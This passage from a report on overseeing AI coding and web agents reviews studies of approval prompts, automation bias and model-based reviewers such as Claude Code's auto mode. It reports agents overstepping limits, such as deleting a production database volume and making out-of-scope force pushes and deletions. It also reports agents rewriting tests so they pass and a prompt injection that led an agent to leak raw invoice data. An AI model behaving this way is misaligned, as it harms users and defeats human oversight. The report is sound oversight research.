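More recent trials with AI advice have found similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic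 reasoning and the second scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

Fatigue and the rarity of errors are unlikely explanations, because there were only six cases and half contained errors. The score includes the three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the three with errors was probably about twice as large. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from the second group missing helpful advice rather than believing the errors.

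*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with radiologists that found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers got more than half of those cases wrong. An agent can build trust in the same way if it acts correctly many times before making a mistake.

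Specific warnings seem to work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, both derived from three other models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the ratings. If the ratings caused most of the improvement, an approval prompt could help reviewers in a similar way by flagging the few requests that another check found doubtful.

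Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem of poor review gets worse with time. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's observation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they must take over. In their view, supervising agents wears away the skills that supervision requires. They add that if developers train models on users' approvals, the models may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept.

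This is a position paper without new data, and much of its evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Nobody has shown that months of approving an agent's commands make a person worse at spotting a bad one, apart from the inattention that builds up within a session. The remedies are useful even if reviewers don't lose skill this way. One is to plant known errors in the agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

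Another proposal is to have someone who does not benefit from an action decide whether to approve it. With most coding agents, the developer who wants the task finished also answers the approval prompts, and every refusal delays their work. A large company can ask a second person to approve the deletion of a production database, but a freelancer usually has nobody else to ask.

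## What an approval prompt should show

A reviewer can judge an action only by what the approval prompt shows. Most prompts show the command or tool call that the agent proposes to run, but the reviewer needs to know what it will change and whether that change fits the request. Often, the reviewer can't tell either from the text of the command.

In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. The change affected one word on one line, but the approval prompt contained a shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error message if it did not, made the replacement, and searched the file for both words. The prompt also had an option to skip future approvals of the editing command, which can alter any file the agent has permission to change. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. Approving "python3 setup.py",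 for example, allows any code in that file to run, though the command looks routine.

### Showing effects instead of commands

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested whether information about an action's effects leads to better decisions, though they used a model as the reviewer instead of a person. They describe a command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. In one project it deletes only the build folder, but in another, whose build file defines "clean" differently, it deletes the source code and the git history.

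The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox without internet access, records which files the command changed and which connections it attempted, and gives the reviewer a short report. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Its developers used 102 tasks in which the command did hidden damage, each paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command.

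| What the model reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects that a model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects that Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects without the changed text | 13.7% | 2.9% |

When the reviewer was not shown the observed effects of commands, it could reduce harm only by also blocking most of the harmless ones. Predictions did not help it tell harmful commands from harmless ones. Seeing the changed text may also have mattered, but that difference comes from only six tasks.

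A harness can preview a command's effects in a sandbox only if the sandbox can contain them. Running the PocketOS deletion as a preview would have deleted the volume. For requests to other companies' servers, the harness has to look up the target before it asks for approval.

It is also uncertain how much previews help people. A survey by Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs (comparisons of the old and new text) were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. The four included destructive commands and changes to production settings. Diffs may give people something concrete to check, but careful people may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely. Wu and colleagues leave the idea that previews improve decisions as a hypothesis for future studies.

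### Four versions of the same prompt

The most direct evidence about people comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a November 2026 study of requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can recognise the violation only by knowing how the agent made the file.

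The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each person made 12 decisions about email, shared documents or purchasing, which gave 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

The simplest interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact inputs to the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of all the agent's actions. The last contained the same facts as the log but put the consequence directly above the decision buttons, beginning "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It highlighted the log entries that supported this statement and left the reviewer to decide whether the action broke the restriction.

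| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

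The catch rate rose from 45.0% with the simplest interface, a short description, to 75.8% with the summary, while the false alarm rate rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when the researchers organised the same facts into a summary.

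After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points. The 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the summary may have made no difference or even slightly increased unsafe approvals. The evidence that it saved time compared with the log is somewhat better, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

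The summary did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the summary. The researchers suspect that one statement is too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files.

Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary use than in this study. If ten of every 1,000 requests were harmful and the rates in the table stayed the same, replacing the short description with the summary would stop about three more harmful actions. It would also stop about 58 more harmless ones and add nearly five hours of reading. The catch rate would probably be lower than in the study, because people tend to miss rare problems.

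The fuller prompt is therefore best for actions that could do great harm. With the invented figures from the single-action rule, it would save an average of 18.5 minutes per request to delete the storage volume and add less than a minute of reading time and false alarms. For an email to a customer, it would save about 0.4 minutes but add about 0.9.

The study is an imperfect test of faulty delegation because planted text caused the violations, although a reviewer would face much the same decision if the agent had just forgotten the restriction. The participants also always had an explicit restriction to compare with the action, whereas users often leave out the restriction that matters. Someone who had asked an agent to "clean up old branches" would have no written rule about remote branches to check, but they could still notice the problem if they read in a summary that the agent was about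 to delete colleagues' branches.

### Where the summary gets its facts

The facts in the study's summaries came from a separate program that logged the agent's actual tool calls, not from the agent's description of them. When the agent writes a new file, the program gives that file all the sources of the files that went into it:

L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input k)

Here L(x) is the set of sources recorded for x. It may include a source whose contents the agent did not copy, but this is safer than leaving out a confidential one.

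In a separate test without participants, the program detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little information to judge the other six. The interface study assumed that the summaries were correct, so it could not show whether people notice a wrong one. A reviewer who relies on a summary may be less likely to catch a violation that it omits.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this danger in three small studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent guessed the child's ticket price, and only three of those participants noticed.

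The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so some of this gap may be due to task difficulty. Several participants who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

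For the third study, the team built an interface around the list and compared it with the agent's ordinary record of its steps. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record, although the interval for this difference includes zero. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% without it. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 without it.

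The interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent's record described as complete, even when the record was wrong. The researchers suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. In the four-interface study, where the facts came from an independent log, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the summary than with the log. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that the source of the facts explains their different results, but those results are a good reason not to build an approval prompt from the agent's own account.

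### Watching an agent work on screen

When an agent operates a website by clicking and typing, the user can watch it instead of answering a prompt for each action. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this kind of supervision with 22 people and 16 kinds of manipulative web design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others by watching a recording, and letting the recording continue counted as approval.

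Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped with 14 of the 16 manipulative designs, but in their table, people avoided ten more often when supervising the agent than when working alone, two less often, and four equally often. For preselected options, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Much of the benefit came from people stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, though they did not always recognise the manipulation.

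Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. Several checked only the product the agent had selected and ignored the others on the page. Eight described missing actions because they were switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. An approval prompt for a purchase could reduce these problems by showing the item next to the main alternatives and the agent's reason for choosing it, but the study did not test such a prompt.

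### Approving a plan

Many agents can present a plan before they start. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), which describes a planning feature for a spreadsheet agent, explains that this lets users catch wrong assumptions early. People seem to engage with plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic takes the difference as evidence that people examine plans more closely, but there are other possible explanations. A plan contains many decisions, and the user may reject it because of any one. If users objected to 3% of steps and rejected every plan containing such a step, they would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of plans with 16 steps, without paying any more attention to each step. People may also ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult or they expect to discuss it. Anthropic does not give the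 number of plans or define a rejection, which could include a request for a small revision.

Interviews in *Waypoint* (2026), a paper about planning with coding agents, suggest that people often review plans superficially. Six participants skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or just accepted them. One read at most a page before accepting. Participants often checked whether the agent had understood the request, rather than whether its proposal would work. This check helps guard against faulty delegation, but one participant then barely reviewed the finished code because the plan had already covered it.

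A convincing plan can also mislead. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Taking part in the planning and execution helped people correct errors, but it did not make their trust match the quality of the results. In some tasks, their changes made the plan worse. The agent used a much older model, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of current agents, but a better model's wrong plans may be even more plausible.

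A plan can't show dangers that nobody knows about yet. The developer whose 614 folders were really pointers could have approved a sensible plan to rebuild the test copy. At PocketOS, the agent decided to delete the volume only after it ran into a credential mismatch. The harness should therefore ask again when the agent departs from an approved plan. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much wanted it to check with them before departing from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

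### A better prompt for the PocketOS deletion

The table below lists what an approval prompt for the PocketOS deletion could have shown instead of just the volume's identifier, with the evidence for each item.

| Part of the prompt | At PocketOS | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request and any limits, in the user's words | A routine staging task, with no request to delete anything | Unsafe approvals fell by 10.8 points when researchers added the instructions and a log together |
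| The exact target and effect, from system records | Delete the volume that holds the production database and the visible backups | Exact inputs reduced unsafe approvals by 11.7 points; observed effects helped a model reviewer |
| Whether the user can undo the action | Only the hosting company may be able to restore the volume | None of these studies tested this separately |
| What the agent has assumed | Only staging uses this volume (not checked) | People found the most errors with a list of requirements and assumptions, but the tasks differed |

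The agent has to report its own assumptions, so the prompt should label them as the agent's and separate them from facts the harness has confirmed. If the harness can't determine what a volume contains, it should mark the contents as unknown instead of leaving the line out. The reviewer should also be able to open the record behind each statement, as in the four-interface study.

An approval should apply only to the exact action shown in the prompt. If the agent changes the target or another input afterward, the harness needs to ask again. If the prompt includes an option not to be asked again, it should name the files or accounts that option would cover, because a user who approves one edit to one file has not considered every edit the same command could make.

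## Letting a second model review the agent's actions

Even a clear approval prompt doesn't help if nobody is there to read it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and left it working until 5 a.m. A second model can review the agent's actions while the user is asleep. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code.

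### How auto mode decides

Most of the agent's actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code runs tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, immediately and without review. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect those edits later in the project's git history. The reviewer would therefore usually not check an agent's changes to a program's tests, even if the agent rewrote them just to make them pass, as some did in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

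The reviewer checks shell commands, web requests, calls to connected services and file changes outside the project, unless one of the user's own rules already covers them. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The action runs if the reviewer allows it. Otherwise, the same model considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the quick check, so few have to wait for the slow one.

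The reviewer follows written rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, and what counts as permission. A request authorises only what it covers, and anything else the agent chose to do needs the user's agreement. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. According to Anthropic's current documentation, one default rule blocks the agent from deleting a database or similar resource that it did not create and the user did not name. The PocketOS deletion fits that description, though PocketOS was using a different harness.

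### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic left out the explanations because an agent can make a persuasive excuse for an action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It left out the results mainly because they might include a file or web page where an attacker has planted instructions.

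The company also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. The reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results, possibly because a longer record is harder to judge. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Without the results, the reviewer can lack information it needs to judge an action. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up, and it can't look up whose job it is. Anthropic has since filled one such gap by having Claude Code check for unsaved work before a git command that could discard it, and tell the reviewer whether there is any.

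A similar gap exists for scripts that were already in the project, because the reviewer sees only the command that starts them. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer can read the script in the earlier tool call. Wu and colleagues, who built the Caper system for observing a command's effects, tested six existing safeguards on commands with hidden damage. One was auto mode, with an OpenAI model as the reviewer in place of Anthropic's. At least 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with each of the six safeguards, compared with 7.8% with Caper.

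### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. The agent can also ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to showing approval prompts. In the March version, a run with no user present ended at that point. According to the current documentation, the agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

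The user can overrule many blocks by telling the agent to go ahead, but has to name what makes the action dangerous. For example, a force push overwrites the history of a branch on the server, so the user has to name the branch, and "you can force-push" is not enough. The permission normally covers one action.

The reviewer also enforces restrictions that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads the conversation each time, so both it and the agent can lose a restriction when the harness shortens a long session, whereas a written "deny" rule still applies.

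### Anthropic's tests in March 2026

Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and auto mode blocked 0.4% of them. To measure how often auto mode missed overeager actions, Anthropic used 52 from real sessions that employees had refused at the time or somebody had flagged later. Auto mode allowed 17% of these, or about nine.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. That range accounts for chance but not for how Anthropic found the cases. The set includes only overeager actions that someone noticed, and those that nobody noticed may also be harder for a model to recognise.

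The two-stage design trades some safety for fewer interruptions. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the slower judgement removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. Most blocks may still be false alarms. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, auto mode would block about four harmless actions for each overeager one the agent attempted. This is tolerable because a false alarm usually only makes the agent try something else.

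In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes proposed for a project), and the reviewer took this as consent to a force push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version that worked better overall.

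### Vague requests in independent tests

Outside researchers tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). They gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting branches, in which the purpose was clear but the request left the targets or limits vague. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Part of the reason was that 36.8% of all changes were edits inside the project, which never reached the reviewer. When a cleanup tool was unavailable, for instance, agents edited the files that recorded what existed. The reviewer also made mistakes on the 160 actions that did reach it, allowing 70.3% of those that went too far and blocking 31.9% of those that didn't.

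In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The reviewers were about as likely to block a permitted action as a forbidden one, so these tasks gave no clear evidence that they could tell the two apart.

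Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The high miss rates are therefore mostly due to incomplete instructions, since a second model reading the same instruction cannot supply what the user left out. They are a poor measure of how carefully the reviewers judged.

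The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the agent's limits, such as whose files it could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Harness | Out-of-scope actions approved: vague request | Limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: vague request | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
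| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's figure is 67% here but was 54% earlier because its reviewer did not always give the same answer. In three rounds with the same 24 out-of-scope actions and the original requests, the reviewer approved 13 (54%), 10 (42%) and 16 (67%).

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. But the researchers took the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. A user who forgets to mention remote branches in the request may also forget them when writing the limits.

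Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with a more capable model from the same company. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 second-stage requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

Given these results, one feature of auto mode looks unwise for vague tasks. According to the documentation, auto mode nudges the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, although the agent still asks if the user's prompt explicitly tells it to. The user's answer to such a question would give both models the missing limit.

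### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

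Anthropic reports that 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval involved harm rated 7 or higher in severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions with auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level tested.

Users chose their own mode and may have chosen it according to the task, so this was not a controlled comparison. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work that can cause serious harm, which could make manual approval look less safe even if it isn't.

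Measuring harm as a share of flagged sessions could also make auto mode look safer than manual mode when it is not. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions, and serious harm occurred in ten sessions in each. If the safety systems had flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto sessions, the harmful sessions would make up about 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto sessions. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions or the share it flagged in each mode, so readers cannot rule this out.

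The rating model may also share the reviewer's main weakness. If both took "clean up the PR" as a request for a force push, the reviewer would allow the action and the rating model would record it as requested, leaving the harm out of auto mode's 2.4%. Other biases could raise that figure, since auto mode sessions may run longer and give the agent more chances to cause harm. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode did not cause a surge in serious accidents, but it can't establish that auto mode more than halved them.

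### From option to default

Anthropic introduced the feature in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026 as a research preview on the Team plan. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. Enterprise and API customers still had to turn it on.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the same plans. By November, it was also the default on every plan for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code. Administrators can still turn it off, and organisations with Anthropic's settings for health data start in manual mode.

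The 17% miss rate comes from the March tests, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. The current default reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5.

### How Codex and Kiro use model review

OpenAI added a model reviewer to Codex in April 2026. Codex runs most actions in a sandbox and consults the reviewer only when the agent requests an action outside it (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In the paper's illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, so the user had to step in only three times instead of 720.

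Trębacz and colleagues, who work for OpenAI, report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had also approved, and refused 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour. Artificial examples may be easier to recognise than real ones. The review also doesn't cover damage that the agent does inside the sandbox.

Codex's reviewer has more information than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives tool results and the messages that the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look things up itself. When Yang and colleagues ran the same test procedure with several models, adding tool results cut the miss rate for forbidden job cancellations from 60% to 4% if the request stated the limits. With the original vague requests, adding tool results did not reduce misses overall.

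Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is, and a low risk can outweigh a lack of permission. Even when the limits were stated, the reviewer approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk. In nearly all of these approvals, its reasons included the action being small, limited or reversible.

According to OpenAI, the user reviews actions by default in Codex and has to select the model reviewer. Amazon's coding agent Kiro has offered a similar option since 10 November 2026. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, describe a reviewer that allows routine actions, blocks those it considers unsafe and asks the user when it isn't sure. Asking the user could help with the typical miss in Anthropic's tests, where the danger was clear and only the user's consent was in doubt. But it helps only if the reviewer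 recognises that it is unsure, and Claude Code's reviewer apparently treated the vague requests as sufficient consent.

### What to leave to the model and what to a person

A model reviewer doesn't get tired. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands, and its catch rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to complete its work may treat an approval rule as an obstacle, while a separate reviewer only has to decide whether to allow an action. Model review also covers the many users who had been turning permission checks off and would otherwise have no review.

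Anthropic acknowledges that someone who reads every approval prompt carefully may be worse off with auto mode. That person may know, for example, that a branch belongs to another team even though nobody has written it down, while the reviewing model has only the information it is given. When the agent and its reviewer come from the same company, as they do in Claude Code, their training may also lead them to interpret a vague phrase the same way. A reviewer from another company might reduce that risk, but it would still lack any facts missing from the request.

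Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. With an approval prompt, a particular person allowed the action, even if they barely read the prompt. With auto mode, Anthropic wrote the default rules, an administrator may have added exceptions, and the user may never have changed the default setting. The Gusto engineer accepts that "you’re still responsible for what happens", but in auto mode he would be responsible for decisions he hadn't seen.

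Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Users who switch modes to do this have to know beforehand that the task is high-stakes. At PocketOS, the task was routine until the agent decided to delete a storage volume. Writing rules in advance that require approval for particular actions is safer, and Claude Code applies these rules even in auto mode. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set up auto mode so that it does not approve emails and chat messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright.

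Users may not expect that these rules replace the model's check with the person's. In the order of checks that Anthropic documents, a matching rule decides how an action is handled before it reaches the model reviewer, so the model can't stop a dangerous command that the person approves without reading. An approval rule is therefore best kept for actions where the person knows something the model doesn't, such as who depends on a database, and where the prompt shows enough for them to use that knowledge.

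## Measuring the safeguards and what they cost

Published error rates are a poor guide to how well a safeguard will work in a particular organisation. Auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's March tests and 81% in an outside test with vague requests. An organisation therefore needs its own figures, most of which it can get from the harness's log.

### What to record

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
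|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped ÷ all harmful actions proposed | Using the refusal rate, which also counts harmless actions |
| False alarm rate | Harmless actions stopped ÷ all harmless actions proposed | Reporting it only per action and not per session |
| Prompts per session | Approval prompts and clarifying questions, counted separately | Leaving out sessions in which the user had turned prompts off |
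| Time per decision | Time from opening a prompt to answering it | Ignoring how long the agent waited for somebody to open it |
| Tasks blocked | Share of tasks that the agent could not finish because of a safeguard | Counting blocks after which the agent found a safe alternative |
| Recovery time | Time from the damage to full restoration, with the share restored | Starting the clock when the restoration starts |

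Recovery time depends on whether it is counted from the deletion or from the start of the restoration. In the PocketOS accident, Railway's restoration took 30 minutes but came about two days after the deletion. An organisation can measure its recovery time before an accident by deleting a test copy and timing how long its staff take to notice and restore it.

If false alarms occur independently at a rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 100 reviewed actions has a 33% chance of at least one (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). At Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing people down. But false alarms alone would produce that figure if sessions averaged about 26 reviewed actions, so testing the claim requires checking whether the blocked actions were harmful.

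Asking users whether they feel in control cannot replace these measurements. Participants in Yan's study reported feeling a high degree of control under all three designs, but those who set their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action.

### Testing reviewers with planted requests

The catch rate is the hardest figure to get, because the log doesn't show which approved actions were harmful. Checking a random sample of approvals rarely helps. If 17 of 10,000 approved actions were harmful, a sample of 500 would contain about one of them.

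Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a more direct test for banks. From time to time, the harness shows the reviewer a request that contains a material error, and blocks the action if the reviewer approves it. The researchers would combine the results with logged data on how long reviewers take and how often they refuse a proposal or edit it before approving. If the evidence shows that people approve by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

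A planted request has to contain an error that the reviewer could detect from the prompt. For a support agent, it might be an email addressed to the wrong customer. The harness should insert these requests at random times, so that the organisation can compare reviewers' performance at the start and end of a session. It should discard the planted action even if the reviewer approves it. It should also plant some correct requests that look similar, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything unusual would get a perfect score.

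A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch eight of ten planted errors, the 95% interval for their true catch rate is about 49% to 94%. If they catch 40 of 50, it is about 67% to 89%. Few organisations can plant 50 errors for every reviewer, so the results are better for judging the review process as a whole than for ranking individuals. Hsu and colleagues also call for labour protections and safeguards against using such tests to punish people.

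Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people catch common problems more easily than rare ones. If 20 of 10,000 requests are harmful and the organisation plants 50 more, the harmful share rises from one in 500 to about one in 144. The test may therefore overstate how well reviewers do when no errors are planted. Hsu and colleagues report no results yet, and they list as an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

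They would repeat an assessment after any material change to the agent's model, tools or credentials. They suggest that a coding agent's assessment should expire after a month even if nothing has changed. For agents that work alone and call for help, they would measure how long a person takes to respond and to take competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

Testing a model reviewer also requires planted cases, including some that nobody uses to adjust its rules. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against a set of artificial attacks, the safety company Apollo Research retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Retesting only the attacks it had previously missed would not have revealed these new misses.

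### A month with 10,000 actions

To see how these figures combine, suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a month, 20 of them harmful. Both numbers are invented. The error rates come from Anthropic's experiment with testers and its March tests of auto mode, and the 60% recovery share is roughly what Zhong and colleagues found in public reports.

permanent losses = harmful actions × (1 − catch rate) × (1 − share recovered)

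| | A person approves every action | A model reviews every action |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 83% |
| Time spent on prompts, at 5 seconds each | About 14 hours | None |
| Harmful actions that get through | About 17 | 3 or 4 |
| Harmless actions blocked | Unknown | About 40 |
| Permanent losses | About 7 | 1 or 2 |

Five seconds per prompt is probably too low. Yan's participants took about eight seconds to answer a prompt in plain language, which would bring the total to 22 hours. People in the study of four interfaces typically spent 16 seconds on the short descriptions, which would bring it to about 44 hours. None of these figures includes the time a person needs to get back to other work.

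Even at five seconds per prompt, the company's reviewers spend about five hours for each harmful action they stop. The company could use that time better by asking about fewer actions. Vorwerck describes a tool that an engineer at Nuro built before auto mode existed, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. With a similar tool, the company's reviewers would see 1,000 prompts a month instead of 10,000, and the same 14 hours would allow 50 seconds for each. This works only if the model sends the harmful actions to the reviewers.

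### Why the rates cannot strictly be multiplied

The calculation combines rates from different sets of actions. The 17% miss rate comes from real overeager actions, while the testers' 13.6% comes from planted commands. Auto mode missed 11% of those planted commands. At that rate, about two harmful actions in the example would get through instead of three or four. At the 81% miss rate from the outside test, about 16 would get through, almost as many as with the human reviewers. The model's advantage in the table therefore depends on users giving reasonably clear instructions.

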